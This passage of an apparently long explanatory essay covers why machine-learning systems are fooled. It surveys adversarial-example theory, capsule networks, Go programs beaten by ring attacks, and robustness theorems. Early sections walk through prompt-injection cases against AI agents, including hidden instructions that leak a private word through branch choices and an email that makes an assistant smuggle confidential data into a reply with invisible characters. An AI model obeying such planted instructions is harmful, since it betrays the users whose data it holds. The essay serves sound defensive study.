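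Branches can also leak information. Suppose a program sends a stranger one of two stock replies, depending on whether the quarantined model answers yes or no to a harmless question. A hidden instruction could make the model answer yes only if a private note contains a particular word. Neither reply includes private data, so the labels trigger no warning, but the stranger learns whether the word is there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such a case formally and finds that labels that track data but ignore branches are not enough for some plans.

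### Tired approvers

When the rules don't determine whether an action is safe, most of these designs ask the user. People who see many requests start to approve them without reading. Tighter rules produce more requests, so they can make approval less useful. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The paper introducing CaMeL also lists approval fatigue among the system's limits, along with the work of writing and maintaining the rules.

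A careful user can also miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who unknowingly asks the assistant to reply to an attacker's email. A hidden instruction in the email could make the assistant gather confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The user sees an ordinary draft to the expected person and approves it. Checking drafts by voice, on a smartwatch for example, would be even harder.

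In a June 2026 talk, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the company Pillar Security, also called the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius" but not complete defences, because attacks had worked with only two of the properties present. The talk was reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Fogel contributes to OWASP, a non-profit that ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. Lists of approved commands had sometimes made an attack easier because the commands it needed were already approved. Fogel wants companies to add monitoring that can stop an agent within minutes, and logins that expire quickly.

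### When the answer does the harm

An attack can also succeed without the assistant taking any action. A user might ask whether a supplier has changed its bank details, and a forged email might make the assistant answer yes. The user then pays the attacker, though the assistant has broken no rule. Neither the Rule of Two nor a fixed plan is meant to prevent this, and Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the things its rule doesn't cover. The assistant can show which email an answer came from, but the user still has to notice that something is wrong.

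Containment helps least against jailbreaks. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the explanation itself is the harm, so restricting the chatbot's tools would not prevent it. A developer can limit who uses the chatbot or remove the dangerous knowledge from it, but otherwise has to rely on the model's training and on filters.

Classifiers are a mixed case, because the harm depends on what other software does with the label. A car that brakes whenever its camera reports a stop sign exposes its passengers to all of the classifier's errors. Evtimov and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of sensor, so that an attacker has to fool all of them at once. They also found that doctored objects tended to fool a model in some frames of a video but not in others, so a label that keeps changing could indicate an attack. But a car can't safely ignore a sign just because its classification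 is uncertain, and stopping unnecessarily on a motorway is dangerous too.

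## The case for rethinking machine learning

Limiting what a machine-learning system can do once it is fooled does not make it harder to fool. Some researchers want to remove the weakness itself, which they attribute to the way these systems learn. They argue that each new defence leaves this cause in place, and the next attack exploits it. They agree much less about which part of machine learning is at fault.

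### What the critics want changed

François Chollet, then an AI engineer at Google, said in a 2019 *Nature* article that there were "no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks". Chollet and others wanted to add abilities that pattern-matching networks lacked, such as exploring the world, writing their own code and retaining memories.

Hava Siegelmann, who started DARPA's GARD programme, went further in Communications of the ACM, calling the weakness intrinsic to deep learning because all deep networks learn by backpropagation, however their layers connect. She would happily do without deep learning in security-sensitive work. She also wants systems to choose which questions to ask while they learn, so that nobody can mislead them with hand-picked examples. That should help against poisoned training data, but it is less clear how it would stop someone from altering a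 finished model's input.

Oscar Deniz of the Universidad de Castilla-La Mancha told Communications of the ACM in 2019 that the problem lay in "the current forms of machine learning", which may need new architectures, rather than in the data. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, blamed a particular component, the softmax layer at the end of most classifiers. This layer turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so the network has to pick one of its classes even for a picture that resembles none of them.

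Papernot and Patrick McDaniel built a method that checks, layer by layer, how well the training data support an answer, and gives no answer when the support is weak. An altered picture often resembles one class in the early layers and another in the later ones. Chawin Sitawarin, who developed attacks on the method with David Wagner, said it also gave low scores to some correct answers.

### Patterns that people don't use

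*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the most developed argument, attributing models' vulnerability to what training rewards. Its co-authors included Aleksander Mądry, whose group had established adversarial training.

Ordinary training optimises a classifier only for correct labels, so the classifier uses any pattern that helps. A dog's ears help, but so might a faint texture that no person would notice, and nothing in the training favours the ears. An attacker who may change each pixel only slightly can't remove the ears but can replace the texture with one typical of cats. Blocking that particular attack leaves the classifier reliant on faint textures, which another attack can exploit.

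Ilyas and colleagues define a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every picture:

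E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose two classes, labeled +1 and −1, are equally common, and a feature that is always +1 or −1 matches the label on 90% of pictures in each class. Its usefulness, the average of the feature times the label, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a small change can flip the feature in any picture, the attacker flips it wherever it matches the label. The feature the classifier relied on is then wrong on every picture, and the average falls to −1.

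On this account, adversarial training is more than a patch because it changes what training rewards. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the method forces a model to ignore information that would help it classify, and that the resulting loss of accuracy is "not necessarily a bad thing". The lower accuracy may be a fairer estimate of how well a model would do if it had to recognise pictures the way people do.

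### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To show that the faint patterns predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which little else matched the labels. For each training picture, they chose a wrong class, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network would assign the picture to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, every label in the new training set would look wrong, such as a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog".

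They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so that all dogs might become "frogs".

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
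| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the strongest evidence, although its figures are the lowest. With random labels, a small adversarial change can add a faint trace of something people do use, such as a colour, and the new classifier might learn from that. With fixed labels, anything a person could recognise is paired with the wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned from the shape of a dog would call ordinary dogs "frogs". The classifier trained on fixed labels still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns that people don't use.

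The team also removed such patterns from a training set. For each picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. The new picture therefore kept mainly the patterns in the original that the robust network used. A classifier trained normally on these pictures had good accuracy both on ordinary test pictures and under attack. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

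The same training method produced a robust or a fragile classifier depending on the data, which is a problem for Deniz's view that the data are not to blame. Developers still can't avoid adversarial training, though, because they need an adversarially trained network to make the cleaned-up pictures.

The same idea could explain transfer, in which a change that fools one network often fools another, because networks trained on similar data would pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks made against the original network.

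"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concluded that robust models would need "human priors", or built-in preferences for the patterns people use, in their training. Training models to withstand small pixel changes is a crude way of doing this. According to Communications of the ACM, a team led by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen found that completely different pictures can get the same answer from a network, and that adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this.

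### Some errors are only errors

Two replies published in August 2019 questioned what the experiment showed. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without any adversarial changes. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test pictures correctly, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures that the network misclassified, each labeled with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on only these pictures classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

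Wallace argues that a network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass as a frog, that label teaches the next network that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures then classified 91% of real digits correctly.

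Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that this restated their own hypothesis. The new network could learn something true about frogs from the mistakes only if the first network had learned something true about frogs.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised a stronger objection by building adversarial examples that contained no useful pattern. He searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still gave the right answer. With a budget of 8/255, these examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with a transfer rate of 52.1% for standard attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with his examples, the new classifier got 2.5% of ordinary pictures right.

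Nakkiran also made a dataset with no faint patterns to exploit. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could separate the two classes even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A standard network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the training procedure caused the vulnerability in this case.

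Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs in this sense, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs would not remove the other adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction, and uses "adversarial bugs" for blind spots that belong to one set of weights. The distinction matters to defenders because Nakkiran's bugs hardly transferred between models. An attacker without access to the model depends mostly on the shared patterns, while one who has downloaded it can use both the patterns and the bugs.

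The claim that the patterns mean nothing to people is also open to doubt. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given them. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at a rate well above chance. People may therefore notice some of what the networks use without normally relying on it, and human and machine vision would then differ less than Ilyas and colleagues suggest.

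### Too many features in too few neurons

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. In a layer with 512 neurons, each pattern of activity is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the network can represent a concept such as "fur" as a direction in that space. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the network represents more concepts than that, some directions have to overlap, which is called *superposition*. This works well on ordinary pictures because few concepts are present at once, so the overlaps cause little interference.

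An attacker can make them add up. If the network reads off concept j by measuring the activity along its direction vⱼ, the reading is

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other concepts i

Here aᵢ is how strongly concept i is present, and vᵢ·vⱼ measures the overlap between concepts i and j. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other concepts, and the attacker raises each of those by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to the "cat" reading, but together they add 1, as much as a real cat might. The 2014 linear explanation uses similar arithmetic, with pixels instead of concepts inside the network.

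*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The less often each feature appeared, the more features the network packed in and the easier it became to attack. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, producing networks with about half as much overlap between features as ordinary ones.

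In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, as expected if features overlap less in those versions. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last block from about 126 to 351.

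The evidence is weaker than the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper suggests. They could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to test its effect on robustness, so they can't say how much of the problem it causes, though they think it might be the main cause. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, Imperial College London, 2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In small networks, superposition was enough to cause vulnerability, and the direction of attacks was almost exactly what the overlaps between features predicted. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the networks had arranged their features alike, and 5% of the time when the arrangements differed. But the researchers say that superposition is not necessary for vulnerability and that it complements the other explanations.

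The two accounts fit together reasonably well. Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns a network learns, and superposition explains how an attacker can trigger them in combinations that never occur naturally. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If superposition is the main cause, a robust network has to represent fewer concepts or have many more neurons, and no change to the training pictures will remove that requirement. This would also help explain why Mądry's group needed much wider networks for adversarial training.

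### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, were fundamentally flawed, according to TechTalks' *Understanding the limits of CNNs, one of AI's greatest achievements* (2020). He proposed replacing them with *capsules*, each a group of neurons that represents one thing, such as a nose, along with its position and orientation relative to the viewer.

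Each capsule votes on the larger object that its part might belong to. A nose capsule predicts where the face would be and which way it would point, and so does a mouth capsule. If the predictions agree, the network detects a face. An attacker would then have to make many votes agree on the same wrong object, not just raise a total.

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) tested a capsule network on photographs of toys. It made 45% fewer errors than the best earlier system and had 310,000 parameters, compared with 4.2 million in their convolutional network. It also resisted attacks much better than the convolutional network, but they tested it only with the one-step gradient attack and a simple multi-step version.

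Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, tried stronger attacks on capsule networks that used an earlier voting method and on convolutional networks of almost equal accuracy. The table gives the average size of the change needed to fool each network, so larger numbers mean greater robustness. DeepFool looks for the nearest wrong answer, whatever it is, while the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that produces a chosen wrong answer.

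| Pictures | DeepFool: convolutional | DeepFool: capsule | Carlini–Wagner: convolutional | Carlini–Wagner: capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.07 | 2.02 | 1.40 | 1.82 |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The capsule network looked about twice as robust to the DeepFool attack on the three simpler datasets, but against Carlini–Wagner it kept an advantage only on handwritten digits. On photographs, it was easier to fool with either attack.

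Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, found that capsule networks were more robust overall than a traditional convolutional network of similar size, but that the voting procedure contributed little. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, studied rotated, stretched and overlapping images instead of attacks, and found that the voting could even do harm. Any advantage capsules have therefore probably doesn't come from the voting, which was supposed to provide it.

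### Brains, generators and marked text

Other designs borrow from the brain. James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT, and others have found broad similarities between deep networks and the visual cortex of primates, so a network that copies the cortex more closely might share some of its robustness. In 2020 a team that included DiCarlo put a fixed simulation of the cortex's first stage in front of ordinary networks, which made the networks harder to fool with small changes to images. Random noise in the simulation accounted for part of the gain.

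Generative classifiers learn what each class looks like and pick the class that best accounts for the whole picture, so a faint texture should count for less. They have done well against attacks on handwritten digits but have struggled to match ordinary classifiers on photographs. A team at the University of Maryland instead used a generative model to rebuild each picture without the fine noise of a typical attack. Communications of the ACM reports that this defence was hard to fool until another team warped the pictures on a larger scale.

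For language models, the equivalent would be a network that can distinguish instructions from data. An ordinary model turns a given token into the same list of numbers whether it came from the user or from a stranger's email. But the software that feeds the model can track each token's source, so it can alter the numbers for the email's tokens before the network processes them. ASIDE, a 2025 design, rotates them through a fixed angle. An attacker can type any word, including a fake label, but can't undo the rotation. The ASIDE paper reported clearer separation of instructions from data and better resistance to prompt injection on standard tests, with no loss of usefulness.

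The rotation gives the network a signal that an attacker can't forge, but the network still has to learn from examples not to follow instructions in text that carries it. What it learns could fail on an unfamiliar attack. Systems such as CaMeL avoid that risk by leaving enforcement to ordinary software.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go is a useful test of these ideas because it rules out most of the usual explanations for a system's vulnerability. The best programs play far better than any person, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and improving a program's worst-case play need not weaken its ordinary play. Yet an attacking program that lost to human amateurs beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. It won by steering KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo failed to detect was in danger of capture. People can learn to use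 this attack, and novices can easily learn to defend against it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo. The first was one its developer had already adopted, adding ring positions to the training. For the second, they trained a version through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because the developer suspected that convolutional networks judged groups of stones by a local rule that failed on large groups.

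They then trained new attackers against each version. The attackers could query the defended program but could not see its weights. In the table, search is the number of steps the defended program took to examine possible play before each move. KataGo needs about 64 steps to play better than any human.

| Defence | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
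| Added positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

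The defences helped somewhat. The version trained for nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had already faced, and the new attacker almost always failed when the program searched for longer. However, that attacker had required less than 5% of the computing power spent on training the program. Most successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people found these no harder to handle than the original.

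Critics of current methods can point out that thousands of examples failed to teach the program an idea that a human beginner grasps quickly. But changing the architecture didn't teach it either. At 512 search steps, the transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns mainly from games against itself and may never discover certain mistakes. They suggest keeping the neural network but training it against a varied population of opponents, or updating it while attackers are probing it.

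### Whether anything has done better

The main reply to the critics is that nobody has built the alternative. Hinton's capsule network correctly classified about 88% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 99.5% for the best standard classifier and about 94% for the most robust one. Adversarially trained networks still led the robustness rankings in July 2026. The 2026 research on superposition and on adversarial bugs helps explain why networks are vulnerable but offers no replacement for them.

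Critics could fairly answer that the comparison is lopsided. Hinton's group tested capsules in small networks, while other researchers have trained conventional robust networks on tens of millions of synthetic images. A design that was better in principle might still lose to an older one with far more resources. But people could use that argument to excuse almost any failure, and capsules lost to convolutional networks of similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, where neither side had such an advantage.

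AI's rapid progress since 2019 doesn't settle whether machine learning needs rethinking, because a capable system can still be brittle. KataGo was already superhuman at Go when a weak player could beat it. Chollet's list is a better test. Developers have since built agents on deep networks that write and run code and keep memories between tasks. They added these abilities without replacing deep learning, but planted instructions can still hijack the agents, so the new abilities haven't fixed the brittleness.

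Bruce Draper, who took over GARD from Siegelmann, told Communications of the ACM that there was very likely "no silver bullet" against adversarial attacks, and that people can be misled too, for example by camouflage. Machines surprise people because they are fooled by different things. A system redesigned to use the same clues as people would probably share their blind spots, but people would find its mistakes easier to anticipate.

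## Can a learning system be robust to every attack?

If every learning system has weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, neither more training nor a new design will remove them, and developers can only make attacks harder or limit the damage. Since 2018 theorists have proved several results that seem to suggest every system does have such weaknesses. The results for images depend on assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for real photographs under the small changes used in tests. There is a stronger case that no filter for language models can be perfect, although the proof NIST publicised in June 2026 doesn't establish it.

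### Errors close to every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suspected that adversarial examples arise from the high number of dimensions in the data. A picture with 500 pixel values is a point in a space of 500 dimensions, where distances behave oddly. They gave a small network the artificial task of telling whether a point in such a space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

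The network trained on 50 million random points and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search that moved only along the inner sphere found misclassified points an average of 0.18 from where it started. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task, whatever its design:

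average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(a)/√d

Here a is the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets right, d is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function that also appears in randomized smoothing. For a classifier with a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so a typical point lies within about 0.10 of an error. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, nearly 14 times as far.

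On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a point's squared coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045. Almost all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever pole you choose. A classifier's errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, close to most points.

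Reducing the error rate increases the distance only slowly. To double it, the classifier would have to cut its errors from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million.

A classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples, so the theorem doesn't make them unavoidable. On the spheres, such a classifier only has to check whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre. A network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect solution when it had an unlimited supply of training points, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another method of producing a robust classifier for this task.

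Real images also allow more robustness than the spheres do. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors only 1.3 away. The errors were therefore this close mostly because of the network, not the geometry of the digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

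Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that comes closer to real images. They considered all possible pictures whose values lie between 0 and 1, and any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of them. The share of that class's pictures that the classifier either misreads already or would misread after a change of length ε is at least

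1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U measures how tightly the class's pictures cluster. If they are spread evenly over all possible images, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough to get 99.97% of them misclassified. That change is small for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 colour values, because the two most distant possible images are 55 apart.

Photographs are far from evenly spread, however. If every value in a class's pictures stayed within half of its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. The standard test allows a length of at most 1.74. Real classes probably cluster much more tightly than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

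Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that larger pictures are inherently harder to defend. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this makes no real difference to the best possible robustness. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attributed to the training. A network trained on CIFAR-10 was much easier to fool than one trained on enlarged digits with almost the same number of values per image, even after adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their size.

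"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" calls the question in its title "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes to the input are measured. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs, so the exact limit for them is unknown.

### The price in accuracy, data and size

Other theorists have assumed that robust classifiers may exist and calculated what a developer would have to give up to get one.

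Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which making a model robust lowers its accuracy. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong cue, which matches the class 95% of the time and which a small change can't flip. It also has many weak cues, say 10,000. Each weak cue is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class, so on its own it predicts the class barely better than a coin toss.

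Averaging the weak cues reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the shift, and the average is then right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can move every weak cue by 0.06 turns the shift around, and the average is wrong more than 99% of the time. Any classifier that is right on more than 95% of ordinary examples must rely partly on the weak cues, so Tsipras and colleagues could prove that

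robust accuracy ≤ e × r/(1 − r)

where e is the classifier's error rate on ordinary examples and r is the reliability of the strong cue. With r at 0.95, the limit is 19 times e.

| Accuracy on ordinary examples | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

More data would not help, because the conflict is in the problem itself. But the accuracy lost depends on how reliable the strong cue is. If it were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could use it alone and lose almost nothing. For photographs, the unavoidable loss therefore depends on how well the cues that survive small changes identify what is in the picture. The accuracy that today's robust models lose, described earlier, doesn't show this, since some of the loss may come from imperfect training.

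*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that robustness can require more training examples than ordinary accuracy. It studies two classes that form overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. At the right level of noise, a single labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary points. To resist an attacker who can change every value by a fixed small amount, any learning method needs on the order of √d examples, give or take a logarithmic factor. With too few examples, its robust accuracy can be no better than chance. √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The theorem leaves the constants open, so these numbers show only how the gap grows with image size.

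In a second problem, where every value was either +1 or −1, rounding the attacked values back to +1 or −1 completely removed the need for extra training examples. This probably helps explain why researchers made early progress on handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, the same group's network learned to classify all its attacked training pictures correctly, but only 47% of attacked test pictures.

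Developers can collect the extra training examples that robustness requires. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) showed that these examples don't need labels, because a model can learn to give consistent answers without knowing which answer is right. Unlabeled examples are much cheaper to collect.

A result from September 2026 changes the picture further. Until this year, the best general guarantee for robust learning required a number of examples that could grow exponentially with the complexity of the classifiers. The standard measure of complexity is the VC dimension, v, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, a learner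 can reach a robust error of e with about

C × v/e

examples, where C is a constant, plus a small term that covers the risk of an unlucky sample. Ordinary learning needs the same number in the worst case. If the family has no perfectly robust classifier, about v/e² examples, again times a constant, are enough to get within e of the best one. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had proved the first of these rates slightly earlier.

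This result compares worst cases, so it doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers on 3,072 values have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so on the hardest data they need roughly 300,000 examples to reach 1% error, with or without an attacker. The two clouds are easy data, where an ordinary learner needs one example and a robust one needs dozens.

The method in both papers trains many classifiers on random selections of the examples, each with an idealised version of adversarial training, and takes a majority vote. A single classifier trained this way can fail however much data it gets. Each classifier in the vote may still have a weak spot near a given picture, but these tend to lie in different places, so no single change fools most of them.

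The new theorems therefore remove the fear that robustness always needs a hopeless amount of data, but they leave other obstacles in place:

- The learner does only about as well as the best robust classifier in the family, which may be poor.
- It has to know in advance which changes the attacker can make, and nobody can list these for jailbreaks.
- Real adversarial training only approximates the idealised step.
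- Montasser proved that for some families a learner has to run that step at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, which is about 2 million times when v is 20. For those families, the cost moves from data to computing.

The price can also be in the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with P parameters that fits n training examples of d values each. They measured its steepness, the most its output can change for a given change in the input, since a steep model is easy to fool. Leaving out a factor that depends on noise in the labels, they proved that

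steepness ≥ about √(n × d/P)

The core of the proof is a counting argument. When the data has a large number of dimensions, d, a smooth function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so the chance that a given function of steepness L matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent only about e^P meaningfully different functions, so P must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit. A smooth model therefore needs about n × d parameters, whereas n are enough just to fit the examples.

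Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The largest robust models at the time had up to 1 billion. They called the estimate highly speculative because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, and nobody knows how many. The billion-parameter ImageNet model described earlier is below that range.

Their theorem also requires the model to fit its examples more closely than the noise in the labels justifies. A developer can avoid that by stopping the training early, which has helped in experiments. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a large model is robust, since it only rules out robustness in small ones. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to more kinds of data and to models with several outputs, so the basic result doesn't seem to depend on one convenient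 set of assumptions.

### What people can do

The geometric theorems cover every possible classifier, including a person looking at a photograph. If people recognise photographs correctly after any change of up to 8/255, then the conditions that make adversarial examples unavoidable can't hold for photographs at that size of change. The cues that survive small changes must then also be good enough for accurate recognition, so robustness would reduce accuracy only slightly.

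Everyday experience supports this, since most altered images look the same to us as the originals. People also did much better than the best model in the human test by Bartoldson's group, but the attacks were aimed at the model. Nobody can calculate a brain's gradient to find the change most likely to fool a person.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed changes to pictures that would fool ten networks at once, hoping they would also fool people. They added a layer to each network that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. Then 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

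In the main test, the changes went up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit. People could see them, but an unhurried viewer would still have named the right animal. To check that people weren't making mistakes just because the picture was messier, the team also showed pictures with the same pattern added upside down. In another condition, the changes went up to 40 steps and neither of the answers offered was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would label it a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog.

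Elsayed and colleagues found that the altered pictures influenced people's choices, so human vision is not completely immune to changes designed for machines. But they deliberately showed the pictures only briefly, so that the brain would have little time to re-examine them and would work more like a simple network that processes its input once. The experiment is weak evidence about what people do with more time and smaller changes.

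The experiment had a practical purpose. Proof that the brain resists these attacks would show that a robust mechanism exists and is worth looking for, while proof that it doesn't would suggest building systems that stay secure even when the model inside them is fooled. The result leaves both approaches reasonable, though I don't expect anyone to give up on robust vision because of a test that used larger changes to the images and gave people only a fraction of a second to look.

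### Gödel and guardrails

Vassilev makes a logical argument about language models, and NIST's press release on the proof quotes its conclusion that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The proof assumes a checker that approves a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. It goes like this:

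1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text in front of it.
2. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs are shorter than that, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
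3. Suppose the checker could approve a proof of this statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x that the checker approves.
4. This program would be short. Apart from a fixed part, it contains only the number n, and even a million takes just 20 bits to write down. So a program much shorter than n bits would output x, which contradicts the statement.
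5. The checker therefore never approves the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

The argument is valid as a result about program lengths, but the conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow from it. A filter can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev also takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks, so the proof never produces one that gets through. A filter that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample, because no prompt can get past it, even though it is useless.

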